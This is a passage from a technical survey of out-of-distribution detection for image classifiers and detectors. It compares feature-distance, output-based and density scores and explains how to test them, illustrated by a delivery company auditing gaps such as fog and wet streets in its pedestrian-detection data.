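The k-th nearest neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Sun and colleagues divide each feature vector by its length, z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and measure how far the new image is from the k-th closest training image:

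s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Dividing each feature vector by its length lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points in experiments on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Ordinary images tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, so without the division even two ordinary images can be far apart.

Sun and colleagues chose the k that gave the best detection, which was 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Someone checking a dataset can instead set k to the number of examples they consider sufficient, because the score is low only if at least k training images are close to the new one. The delivery company has 12 daytime pictures of fog. With k = 1, a new foggy picture will probably have a close neighbour among the 12 and get a low score. With k = 50, its 50th neighbour has to be a picture without fog, so the score will be high if the network distinguishes fog from clear air. The company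 has to remove near-duplicates before scoring, because 200 frames from one street on one evening would satisfy k = 50 without adding much variety.

Computing the score requires storing the feature vectors of the training images, which take about 80 megabytes for 10,000 images and 2,048 features. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image, including the network's own pass, compared with 7.0 for scores based on the outputs and 35.8 for the Mahalanobis distance. Using a random 1% of the training images, with k reduced in proportion, worked almost as well and added no measurable time. This shortcut is unsuitable for finding gaps in the company's dataset, because a 1% sample has a nearly 90% chance of containing none of the 12 foggy images, and the score would then make fog look absent from the dataset rather than rare.

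### Which network should supply the features

Feature vectors can come from the deployed model or from a general network that somebody else has trained on a large and varied collection. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compared the two on street scenes. Their training data were the Cityscapes photographs of city streets. A whole street scene has no single class, so they did without class means and fitted a density to all the feature vectors together. One option was a Gaussian mixture,

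p(f) = Σₖ πₖ N(f; μₖ, Σₖ)

in which each of several Gaussian clusters has a weight πₖ, a mean and a covariance matrix. The other was a normalizing flow over feature vectors, which is far smaller than one over pixels. In both cases the OOD score is −log p(f).

The general networks included CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions, and Grounding DINO, trained to find objects described in words. The driving network was a ResNet-50 model that labels each pixel of a scene. The AUROC values were:

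| Score and network | Real obstacles on the road | Objects inserted by computer | Synthetic dense fog | Synthetic rain on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, driving network | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| k-th neighbour, driving network | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Gradient size, driving network | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian mixture, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
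| Gaussian mixture, ResNet-50 from CLIP | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Normalizing flow, Grounding DINO | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The top and bottom rows differ in both the network and the kind of score, so the gap between them can't be attributed to either alone. The two Gaussian mixtures are a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture and a density model but differ in the network's training data. CLIP's broader training helped with new objects, but it did slightly worse on fog and rain. The gradient score measures how much an image would change the network's weights in a further training step. Its results show that the driving network contains information about the weather that the energy and nearest-neighbour scores failed to extract.

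Real weather was harder to detect. The flow on Grounding DINO's features still accepted about 35% of the OOD photographs taken in rain but without drops on the lens, at the 95% threshold. This matters for the delivery company because wet streets are one of the gaps in its dataset.

The general network's scores had some relation to the deployed model's mistakes, even though they were computed without any information about that model. Keser and colleagues applied driving networks trained on Cityscapes to street scenes from India, then discarded the 75% of images with the lowest likelihood under the flow. The ResNet-50 model's overlap with the correct labels rose from 43.6% on all the images to 49.4% on the remaining ones.

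This method requires a second network running alongside the first, and a vehicle may not have enough computing power for both. The company can instead score logged images overnight, because a search for gaps in the training data doesn't need an answer within milliseconds.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

A classifier ends by producing one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

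pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed using the largest of these probabilities as a confidence. The OOD score is then

s(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

The score requires no training images, no fitting and almost no computation beyond what the classifier already does. A team that has bought a model without its training data may have little else to use. However, the score measures uncertainty about which of the known classes is correct, so an ordinary street picture in which a cyclist half covers a pedestrian may get a high score. An unfamiliar object gets a low score if it has features that the network associates strongly with one class.

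The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as their proportions:

E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

T is a constant, usually 1, and a higher energy indicates a more unusual image. Suppose one image has the logits 10, 2 and 1, and another has 5, −3 and −4. The differences between the logits are the same, so both images get a largest probability of 0.9995. Their energies are about −10 and −5. The second image produced much weaker evidence for every class, and softmax discards that information. With T = 1 the two scores are linked by

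log maxₖ pₖ = E(x) + maxₖ zₖ

which means that softmax confidence is the energy shifted by the largest logit. That logit tends to be higher for ordinary images, where the energy tends to be lower, so the two partly cancel. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a pair of real images, one ordinary and one OOD, with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 and energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

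In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, energy did better than softmax confidence, with an average FPR95 of 58% compared with 67%. But energy was no better than guessing on Keser and colleagues' street scenes.

Some classes get larger logits than others on ordinary images, even when the evidence in the picture is no stronger. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this bias by averaging each class's logit over in-distribution images, subtracting these averages from the new image's logits, and putting the differences into the energy formula. It needs in-distribution images only to calculate the averages.

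A pedestrian detector draws boxes around what it finds, and these outputs are less convenient to score. Dario and colleagues checked the last-layer values for each detected box. Such a monitor has nothing to check where the detector finds no box, which may be what happens when the detector misses a pedestrian on a wet street at night.

### What a model-based score measures

Most of the literature calls all of these numbers OOD scores, but Dario and colleagues argue that only scores computed from the input, perhaps with metadata, are about the data. A score that uses the deployed model's features or outputs also reflects how the model interprets the image, so an alarm could mean either that the image is unlike the training data or that the model has processed a familiar image badly. They therefore classify the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, softmax confidence and energy as out-of-model-scope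 monitoring when these are computed from the deployed model.

This is stricter than common usage, and it slightly understates the value of the distance scores. A nearest-neighbour distance in the deployed model's features still compares the new image with the training images. That comparison may even be useful, because those features concentrate on what matters for the task. A score based on pixels or general features might change because of new advertising on the bus shelters, which makes no difference to finding pedestrians.

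For auditing a dataset, though, Dario and colleagues have the better argument. Suppose the delivery company retrains its model on the same 10,000 pictures with a different random start. The dataset and its gaps stay the same, but every score based on the deployed model will change, and some images will cross the threshold in one direction or the other. A finding about the dataset should not change when the model is retrained. Scores based on image statistics, a separately trained autoencoder or a fixed general network stay the same, as long as the company does not alter the tool that computes them.

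A general network has blind spots too, but it is the same for every version of the pedestrian detector, and its errors don't come from the company's training set. If the company never photographed wet asphalt at night, nothing in training pushed its own model to learn features that represent it. A wet-road image may then lie close to the training data in that model's features because of the gap the company is trying to find. The general network's broader training collection probably includes wet roads.

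The company gains most by computing one score of each kind and comparing them. In the earlier example, a street at late dusk should score high in the general features and normal in the deployed model, which points to a gap in the training data that the model handles by generalising. A wet street at night may score high on both, and the company should collect more pictures of that kind first. The pedestrian against a patterned wall may score high only in the deployed model, which suggests a weakness in the model that more pictures of ordinary sunny streets may not fix. These are only expectations about where to look first.

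If only model-based scores are available, the company can train a second model on the same data and score the images again. If only one model flags an image, the cause is more likely to be an error in that model than a difference in the image. Agreement is less informative, because models trained on the same images can make the same errors.

### Two methods from 2026

Until recently, feature-based scoring meant choosing between the Mahalanobis distance, which is compact but assumes Gaussian clusters, and nearest neighbours, which assumes little but requires storing the training vectors. Two methods published in 2026 are a compromise between them.

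Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, sort the training images of each class into clusters and record the smallest and largest value of every monitored feature in each cluster. These ranges form a box. The simplest version of the score counts how many features of the new image fall outside their range, for the best-fitting cluster of the predicted class:

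s(x) = min over clusters c of #{i : φᵢ(x) < L_c,i or φᵢ(x) > U_c,i}

Here φᵢ(x) is the i-th monitored feature, and L and U are the lower and upper limits. One variant adds up how far the features fall outside their limits, and another averages the score over all classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of images in the class, so a class with 500 images needs only 22 boxes. When new training images arrive, developers can update the limits without refitting a distribution.

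The method monitors earlier layers of the network as well as the last one. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and later ones to whole objects. On OOD images that differ strongly from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the counting score had an average FPR95 of 41%, compared with 54% for nearest neighbours and 72% for the Mahalanobis distance. On OOD images similar to the training classes, it did worse than nearest neighbours, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.80. Adding earlier layers widened this difference, because similar objects share the same edges and textures. The results of Yahiaoui and colleagues are therefore a reason to choose layers by the kind of gap one expects, with earlier layers for changes in appearance such as wet asphalt and later ones for new kinds of object.

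Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the diversity of the training set and ask how much one new image would add to it. For the feature vectors of a class, each scaled to length 1, they form the matrix ρ = XᵀX/N, where the rows of X are the N vectors. The diversity is

VS = 1 / Tr(ρ²)

where Tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. If all the images in a class have the same feature vector, the diversity is 1. If they divide equally between two perpendicular directions, it is 2. The novelty of an image for that class is the increase in log VS when it joins the class. Pasarkar and Dieng approximate this using only the main direction of each class, then add up the novelties over the most probable classes, weighted by class size and the classifier's probabilities. They can also subtract a similar term for the training set as a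 whole.

The approximation makes the score fast to compute. With a ResNet-50 network on the paper's hardware, it took 0.78 milliseconds per image, including the network's forward pass. The next most accurate method, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, took 64.7 milliseconds, and the fastest scores based on outputs alone took 0.59. Averaged over three networks trained on ImageNet, the score's FPR95 was 39%, compared with 45% for the Mahalanobis variant. But other methods did better on ResNet-50 alone, and one had a slightly lower average FPR95 on CIFAR-100.

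For a classifier on a device with little computing power, this removes most of the reason to settle for softmax confidence or energy. It changes less for an audit of street scenes, because the score uses the deployed model's features and probabilities and summarises each class by a single direction. If a class had 9,800 day pictures and 200 night pictures, the day pictures would determine that direction almost entirely, so the score would be a poor measure of how well the dataset covers night scenes.

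The choice of score depends on what the company wants to learn:

| Purpose | Suitable score | What it needs | Uses the deployed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice changes in light, fog, blur or exposure | Image statistics | Their ranges in the training images | no |
| Locate a damaged or strange area in a picture | Reconstruction error, pixel by pixel | A separately trained autoencoder | no |
| Find conditions or objects with too few training images | Distance to the k-th neighbour in general features | A general network and the vectors of all training images | no |
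| Do the same with little storage | Gaussian mixture or flow on general features | A general network and the fitted density | no |
| Find images that the deployed model represents unusually | Mahalanobis distance or bounding boxes | Statistics of the model's features on the training images | yes |
| Detect new classes quickly while a classifier runs | Vendi Novelty Score | One direction per class and the classifier's probabilities | yes |
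| Flag doubtful answers without access to the training images | Energy or softmax confidence | The classifier's logits | yes |

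## Why a score can miss an image unlike the training data

Any of these scores can rate an image unlike the training data as ordinary, and a more sophisticated formula often doesn't help. Li and colleagues argue that the most common scores measure the wrong thing. A distance between feature vectors measures whether the network represents an image unusually, and softmax confidence measures whether the network is unsure which of its known labels to assign. An image from a different distribution can still have ordinary features and receive a confident label.

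### Images with the same features

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network on three classes from CIFAR-10: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of new images from those classes correctly. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features that distinguish a cat from a truck also fit a dog, and the network was never trained to tell cats from dogs. The dogs' feature vectors therefore fell almost entirely among the cats', and no formula applied to feature vectors can separate two kinds of image that have the same ones.

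A network with three classes is an extreme case because it has to make so few distinctions. But the delivery company's detector only has to separate pedestrians from everything else, so it may be closer to this case than to a network with 1,000 classes.

For larger networks, Li and colleagues estimated how much information the features lack. They trained a linear classifier (a weighted sum of the features) to distinguish the feature vectors of ordinary ImageNet images from those of OOD images, then measured its AUROC on held-out images. A real detector has no examples of the OOD images in advance, so this result serves as an upper limit. One test set, from *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), contains classes that do not overlap with ImageNet's 1,000. On this set, the classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC even with features from the largest of twelve networks, a version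 of DINOv2 pretrained on 142 million images.

Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because the ceiling applies to weighted sums of the features, and the Mahalanobis distance is a quadratic function of them. If the ordinary images formed a cluster and the OOD images a ring around it, the distance would separate them but a weighted sum would not. In their tests, though, the best of six existing scores consistently performed worse than the linear classifier.

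### Feature directions that carry no signal

Existing scores fall short of the best achievable performance partly because they include features unrelated to how a new image differs from the training data. Suppose a network has 2,048 features that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary images, and a wet street at night shifts one of them by 4. A Mahalanobis distance computed from that feature alone would have an AUROC of about 0.995. With the shifted feature and 31 others, the AUROC would be about 0.88. With all 2,048 features, it would be about 0.57, because the squared distance of an ordinary image averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 64, and the shift adds only 16 to the average.

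Li and colleagues measured this effect by computing the main feature directions from the ordinary and OOD images together, then keeping whichever number of directions between 32 and 256 worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it closed nearly all of the gap to the ceiling.

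The 32 directions computed with ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but worsened it on close-up photographs of textures and on a collection of plants and animals, which are also OOD. Some methods instead use only ordinary images to estimate which directions to discount, but Li and colleagues found that two of these methods, when applied to vision transformers, gave negligible improvement over the plain distance or did worse.

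### Uncertain labels

Scores based on the classifier's outputs have the same problem, since the network computes its outputs from the features. They also don't reliably distinguish an image with an ambiguous label from one unlike the training data. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network's confidence is low. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of the output-based scores was around 0.6. The opposite error occurred with pictures of striped textures, which the networks often classified with high confidence. No output-based score detected these pictures much better than chance.

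Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. The averages for energy, the largest logit and the entropy of the class probabilities were all above 60%. The largest network did better but still accepted 45% to 56% of ImageNet-OOD, depending on the score. All three test sets consist of unfamiliar content, so these figures are little evidence of how well the scores detect changes in weather or lighting.

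### Invariance learned through augmentation

Developers often enlarge a training set with altered copies of its images, such as darkened or blurred ones, that keep the original labels. This practice, called data augmentation, teaches the network to give the same answer despite the change. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) measured the effect inside a network trained on CIFAR-10. In all but the first layer or two, the features changed less in response to an alteration if the network had trained with it.

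If the delivery company randomly darkens its daytime pictures, its detector will probably work better at night. But night pictures will then have feature vectors more like those of daytime pictures, so a score based on those features will be less likely to reveal that the dataset contains only 200 real night pictures. Li and colleagues consider it contradictory to design a network to ignore a shift and then use its outputs to detect that shift.

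In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested how much the training method affects detection by running 21 detection methods on 56 networks with the same architecture and training images. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level reached by standard training, and then declined slightly on average (a rank correlation of −0.08). Some methods declined much more than others. Two popular augmentations, MixUp (which blends pairs of pictures) and CutMix (which pastes part of one picture into another), compressed the features and made the scores of ordinary and OOD images overlap more.

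The pairing of training method and detection method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. A score that worked on last year's pedestrian detector may therefore fail on a newer one, even if the newer one is more accurate. Scores based on distances or feature statistics were comparatively stable.

Networks still respond to some changes in appearance, however. *ImageNet-OOD* describes an image that three recent scores rated as more ordinary than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. After a modest change in the image's appearance, energy rated it as more ordinary than only 83.7% of them, and the other two scores put it at about 61%, although the network's prediction stayed the same. *ImageNet-OOD* treats this sensitivity as a defect because it interferes with detecting new classes, but it is useful to a company that wants to find weather and lighting missing from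 its training data. The main risk is that a score will miss the particular changes that the company's own augmentation imitates.

### Training on example outliers

Another approach is to show the network some OOD images during training. In outlier exposure, developers add a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

The first term is the usual average loss on the training images x with labels y. The second term, weighted by α, is the average loss on the outliers x′, with a target u that gives every class the same probability. The network thus learns to make low-confidence predictions on the outliers.

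Outlier exposure works very well on small benchmarks. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that it raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.93 to 0.99 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD sets. They attributed much of this improvement to the training outliers being close to the test outliers in feature space.

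For larger datasets, outliers that covered the range of possible shifts were hard to find, and the advantage of training with outliers disappeared. For changes in appearance, the average AUROC on ImageNet was 0.77 with ordinary training, 0.71 with photographs of places as outliers, and 0.73 with a broad collection of photographs. For new classes, the average across ImageNet and three more specialised datasets also fell with both kinds of outlier.

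Li and colleagues found a similar dependence when they added a class for "anything else". They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did not reliably put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines.

Outlier exposure can also make the model itself worse. In another of their experiments, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with outliers lost more than 10% in accuracy on images of the known classes with a changed appearance. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off in leading detection methods more generally. Using foggy streets as outliers would be an especially bad choice for the delivery company, because fog is part of its intended domain. The company should label the foggy pictures and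 train on them normally.

### Why better density models need not detect better

A density model of the training images has no class labels to be unsure about, so it may seem to avoid these problems. But in the earlier example with ordinary data from N(0, 1) and OOD data from N(2, 1), an absurdly wrong model reached an AUROC of 0.92 and the correct one only 0.86. The best possible score in that example is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities,

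log [p(x | OOD) / p(x)] = 2x − 2

which simply rises with x. The correct model's score is x²/2 plus a constant, so it rates an ordinary value of −2 as just as suspicious as an OOD value of 2. A model whose mean lies far to the left ranks the values by x alone and so matches the best score.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that likelihood is the optimal score if the OOD data are uniformly distributed, because the OOD density in the numerator of the ratio is then constant. The gaps in a dataset need not be uniformly distributed, and a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is generally not uniform in another. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, conclude that even a perfect density model detects anomalies only under strong assumptions,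 which its users rarely state.

Li and colleagues observed the same conflict in a real network. They fitted a Gaussian cluster to each ImageNet class in the feature space, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. As they did this, the model became worse at describing ordinary images but better at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD.

Models of the pixels can fail more severely. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per pixel value and the CIFAR-10 images 3.46, where lower means more likely. Each picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture, and the density of a typical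 house number is higher by a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰. Two other types of generative model also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood. A flow trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose the d pixel values of the training images are independent and each follows N(0, 1). The log density of a picture is −½ Σ xᵢ² plus a constant, and for ordinary pictures Σ xᵢ² is close to d. An even grey picture, with every value at 0, has the highest density, although the model would practically never generate one. A picture with half the usual contrast has a sum of about d/4, so its density is also higher than an ordinary picture's. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which the model can give simpler images a high density in a region so small that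 it contains very little probability. Fog lowers contrast, so a likelihood score computed from pixels could make a foggy street look more ordinary than a sunny one.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed checking whether the likelihood is close to its usual value, instead of whether it is high. The grey picture fails this test because its likelihood is far above that value. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which quantity one checks. Ordinary pictures in the toy model also have an average pixel value near 0, so the grey picture is typical by that measure.

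Other researchers have compared the likelihoods of two models or corrected for the complexity of the image. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, list the AUROC of several such scores with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data:

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under a diffusion model | 0.09 | 0.52 |
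| Ratio of two models' likelihoods | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Typicality | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Mahalanobis distance in the features of DINOv3, a large general network | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On images of house numbers, both likelihood scores did far worse than guessing. Typicality largely fixes this, but it helps little with CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs as the training images but different classes. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises such fixes for reducing everything a generative model computes to one or a few numbers.

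Likelihood works much better on features than on pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) applied a diffusion model to the features of pretrained networks, and its likelihood performed about as well as the leading scores. A good density model in a good feature space is still a reasonable choice, although improving its fit may not improve detection.

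### Input statistics, broad pretraining and batch tests

Li and colleagues want a score to estimate the probability that an image comes from another distribution, but someone looking for gaps in a dataset often needs less than that. The paper gives the example of a dataset with equal numbers of dogs and cats, divided into 1,000 dog breeds and ten cat breeds. A density model of the breeds will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals. But someone auditing the dataset may want to know that each dog breed has few pictures. The distance to the 50th nearest neighbour gives roughly this information, which is useful whether or not the new image comes from another distribution.

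Their criticism applies most strongly to networks trained only on the known classes. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2 was a strong detector without further training. After further training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it did worse on three of four OOD sets, presumably because it had lost features it did not need to distinguish those classes. This supports using a fixed general network for the audit. With the largest DINOv3 network that Barkley and colleagues tested, a plain Mahalanobis distance without class labels did about as well as a more elaborate score.

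Broad pretraining reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On two harder sets, whose new classes resemble the 200 ImageNet classes used as ordinary data, the same distance reached AUROCs of only 0.865 and 0.908. Irrelevant directions remained a large source of error in the biggest DINOv2 network that Li and colleagues tested. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that learning without labels is bound to fail when what the network learns is independent of the labels that define the known classes.

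Pretrained networks succeed partly because they have already seen similar images. Li and colleagues noticed that performance on ImageNet-OOD jumped among networks whose pretraining had included the larger collection from which that set was drawn. This makes the benchmark a poor test of whether a network can recognise something it has never seen. For the delivery company, the earlier exposure is mostly an advantage, because the company only wants to know what its own dataset lacks. But it does not help with objects newer than the pretrained network, as electric scooters once were.

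Input statistics such as brightness and contrast avoid the problem of learned invariance. The company can measure how dark an image is even if it has trained its detector to ignore darkness. But these statistics miss most new objects.

A batch test comes closest to what Li and colleagues ask for, because it tests whether two groups of images come from the same distribution. It can also detect shifts that are too weak to detect in a single image. In the example with 2,048 features, the wet streets raised the average squared distance by 16, a quarter of its standard deviation. That increase is nearly useless for judging one image, but averaged over 400 independent images it equals five standard errors.

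Adding more images does not help if the features contain no signal of the change. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, changed the mix of scanners in batches of 250 mammogram exams. A test on the diagnostic model's outputs detected 25% of the changes, while tests on the features of trained networks detected at least 80%. In one set of chest X-rays, they reduced the share of women from 44% to 25%. Tests on the diagnostic model's own features did not detect this even in large batches, but tests on the features of networks trained without labels did.

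## Testing a detector before relying on it

Whether a score responds to a missing condition depends on the network, its training and the condition, so the delivery company has to measure it. The company has no pictures of wet streets at night to test on, but it has 688 of wet streets by day. It can remove those from the training set to create a gap similar to the one it fears, then check whether the detector flags the removed pictures.

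### Withholding a condition

The company takes out every wet picture, sets aside the dry pictures from some streets, and fits the score on the rest. If the score uses the pedestrian detector's features, the company also has to retrain that network without the wet pictures, because its existing features have already adapted to wet streets. It then scores the wet pictures and the dry ones it set aside. A useful detector gives most of the wet pictures higher scores than nearly all of the dry ones. After the test, the company puts the wet pictures back and trains the version it will deploy.

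In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) built tests of this kind from medical images. For brain scans, they withheld every scan of the usual type that came from one model of MRI machine. For gallbladder surgery, they trained on video frames without smoke and tested on frames with medium or heavy smoke. *Know Your Space* (2022) withheld a whole hospital from Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images, and trained and tuned its detectors only on images from the other hospitals.

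Withholding a hospital does not always create a gap that matters. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals in that collection ranged from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% at the withheld hospital. Likewise, if the company withholds one of its four towns and the detector flags nothing, the town may look like the other three. The company can check this by training a linear classifier, like the one Li and colleagues used as an upper limit, on labelled pictures from the withheld town and the other three. If the classifier separates the two groups where the detector did not, the fault is in the detector or the set-up of the test.

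Detectors need separate tests for new objects and new conditions. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (Techapanurak and Okatani, 2021) found that the Mahalanobis distance was among the better scores for rejecting irrelevant pictures, such as food shown to a classifier of dogs. But when the network was trained on 20 dog breeds and five other breeds served as the out-of-distribution images, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.79, compared with 0.89 for plain softmax confidence.

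Some benchmarks reward the opposite of what the company wants. In the "full-spectrum" setting of OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark suite, images of known classes count as ordinary even if their appearance has changed, so a detector that flags fog scores lower. Gutbrod and colleagues argue for testing separately whether a detector catches such changes. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) illustrates how far catching them conflicts with detecting new classes. It used odd-looking pictures of known classes, including artistic renditions, as the ordinary images and normal-looking pictures of other classes as the OOD images. Fourteen existing detectors reached AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.69, presumably because they also responded to the odd appearance.

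Detectors can miss realistic gaps in the training data. *Trust Issues* (2020) withheld groups of patients, such as elective admissions, from tables of hospital records. Every model failed to separate the withheld patients from the others, except for newborns in one database, whose records differed the most. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives guidelines for choosing a detector by testing it on one's own dataset. Good results on wet streets by day are only indirect evidence of how a detector will perform on wet streets at night, and no set of known conditions can represent the unknown ones.

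### Splitting the ordinary images by source

The test also needs ordinary images that the detector has not seen, and a random split usually fails to provide them. Suppose the vehicle saves ten frames of each street corner within a few seconds, and the company randomly assigns 30% of all frames to the test set. For any given test frame, the chance that none of the other nine frames of the same corner are in the training set is 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000.

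A test frame with a near-copy in training has a nearest-neighbour distance close to zero, so it looks more ordinary than a picture of a new street. This makes the wet pictures too easy to tell apart from the test frames, which inflates the AUROC. The company will also set its threshold too low and get many more false alarms on new streets than it expected.

Random splits often leave near-duplicates of test images in the training set. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-centre hardware, 75% of the test images had a near-duplicate in training after a random split. *E-Waste-Bench* fixed this by computing a 64-bit fingerprint of each picture, grouping pictures whose fingerprints differed from that of a central picture by at most six bits, and assigning each whole group to one side of the split. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) measured the effect of duplicates on photographs of retail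 products. After a random split, 60.5% of the test photographs had a pixel-identical copy in training. The model recognised the product in 43.8% of those photographs but in only 28.7% of the rest.

Fingerprints do not catch images that come from the same source but look different. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a public set of brain scans and could trace 201 of its 1,600 test images to an earlier collection that recorded which patient each image came from. For 192 of these, the training set contained another slice from the same patient. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) cites experiments on retinal scans in which improper data splitting raised the Matthews correlation, a measure of accuracy from −1 to 1, by up to 0.43.

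The unit for the split depends on how people took the pictures. Wildlife cameras take a burst of frames whenever something moves, and *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) keeps each burst together. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) recovers bursts from old filenames, for instance by combining the camera's identifier with a ten-minute window. It also points out that a fixed camera shows the same background for months, so a test on new sites should keep all the pictures from each camera together. For the delivery company, a sensible unit is one street on one day.

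Splitting the data at random sometimes inflates the score only slightly. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) compared random splits with splits by scene 30 times and found mean AUROCs of 0.913 and 0.903, respectively. The random split scored higher in only 20 of the 30 runs. But the company can't know how large the effect is in its own data until it splits that data by scene, which takes little work.

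### What AUROC and FPR95 hide

AUROC summarises performance over every possible threshold, but the company will use only one. Suppose two detectors score 100 withheld wet pictures as follows:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the wet pictures | 80 above every ordinary picture, 20 at the ordinary median | spread evenly through the top fifth of the ordinary pictures |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
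| Wet pictures missed at a 5% false alarm rate (FPR95) | 20% | 75% |
| Wet pictures missed at a 1% false alarm rate | 20% | 95% |

With A, 80 wet pictures score higher than every ordinary one and the other 20 score higher than half of them, so the AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. With B, each wet picture scores higher than between 80% and 100% of the ordinary ones, with an average of 90%, so the AUROC is also 0.90. The company would much prefer A, although it should look at the 20 missed pictures in case they all show the same thing.

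Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise the field for paying little attention to the threshold and propose a measure that penalises poor separation of the scores. If every ordinary picture scored 0.500 and every wet one 0.501, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a slight drift in the scores could put all the pictures on the same side of the threshold.

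FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, consider rejecting 5% of good items unacceptable in most real applications, so they add FPR99, the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 99% of ordinary ones. Their dataset contains 3.1 million pictures of different small objects, in 444 classes, falling through an industrial sorting machine. They trained networks on four tasks, which ranged from distinguishing seven almond classes to distinguishing 324 kinds of food, and tested 22 detectors on other foods, non-food objects, unrelated photographs and simulated camera faults.

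On other foods, the AUROC was 0.84 for the nearest-neighbour score and 0.87 for OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class to a classifier's outputs. Both had an FPR95 of 44%, but the FPR99 was 66% for nearest neighbours and 80% for OpenMax. So OpenMax did worse at the stricter threshold despite its higher AUROC.

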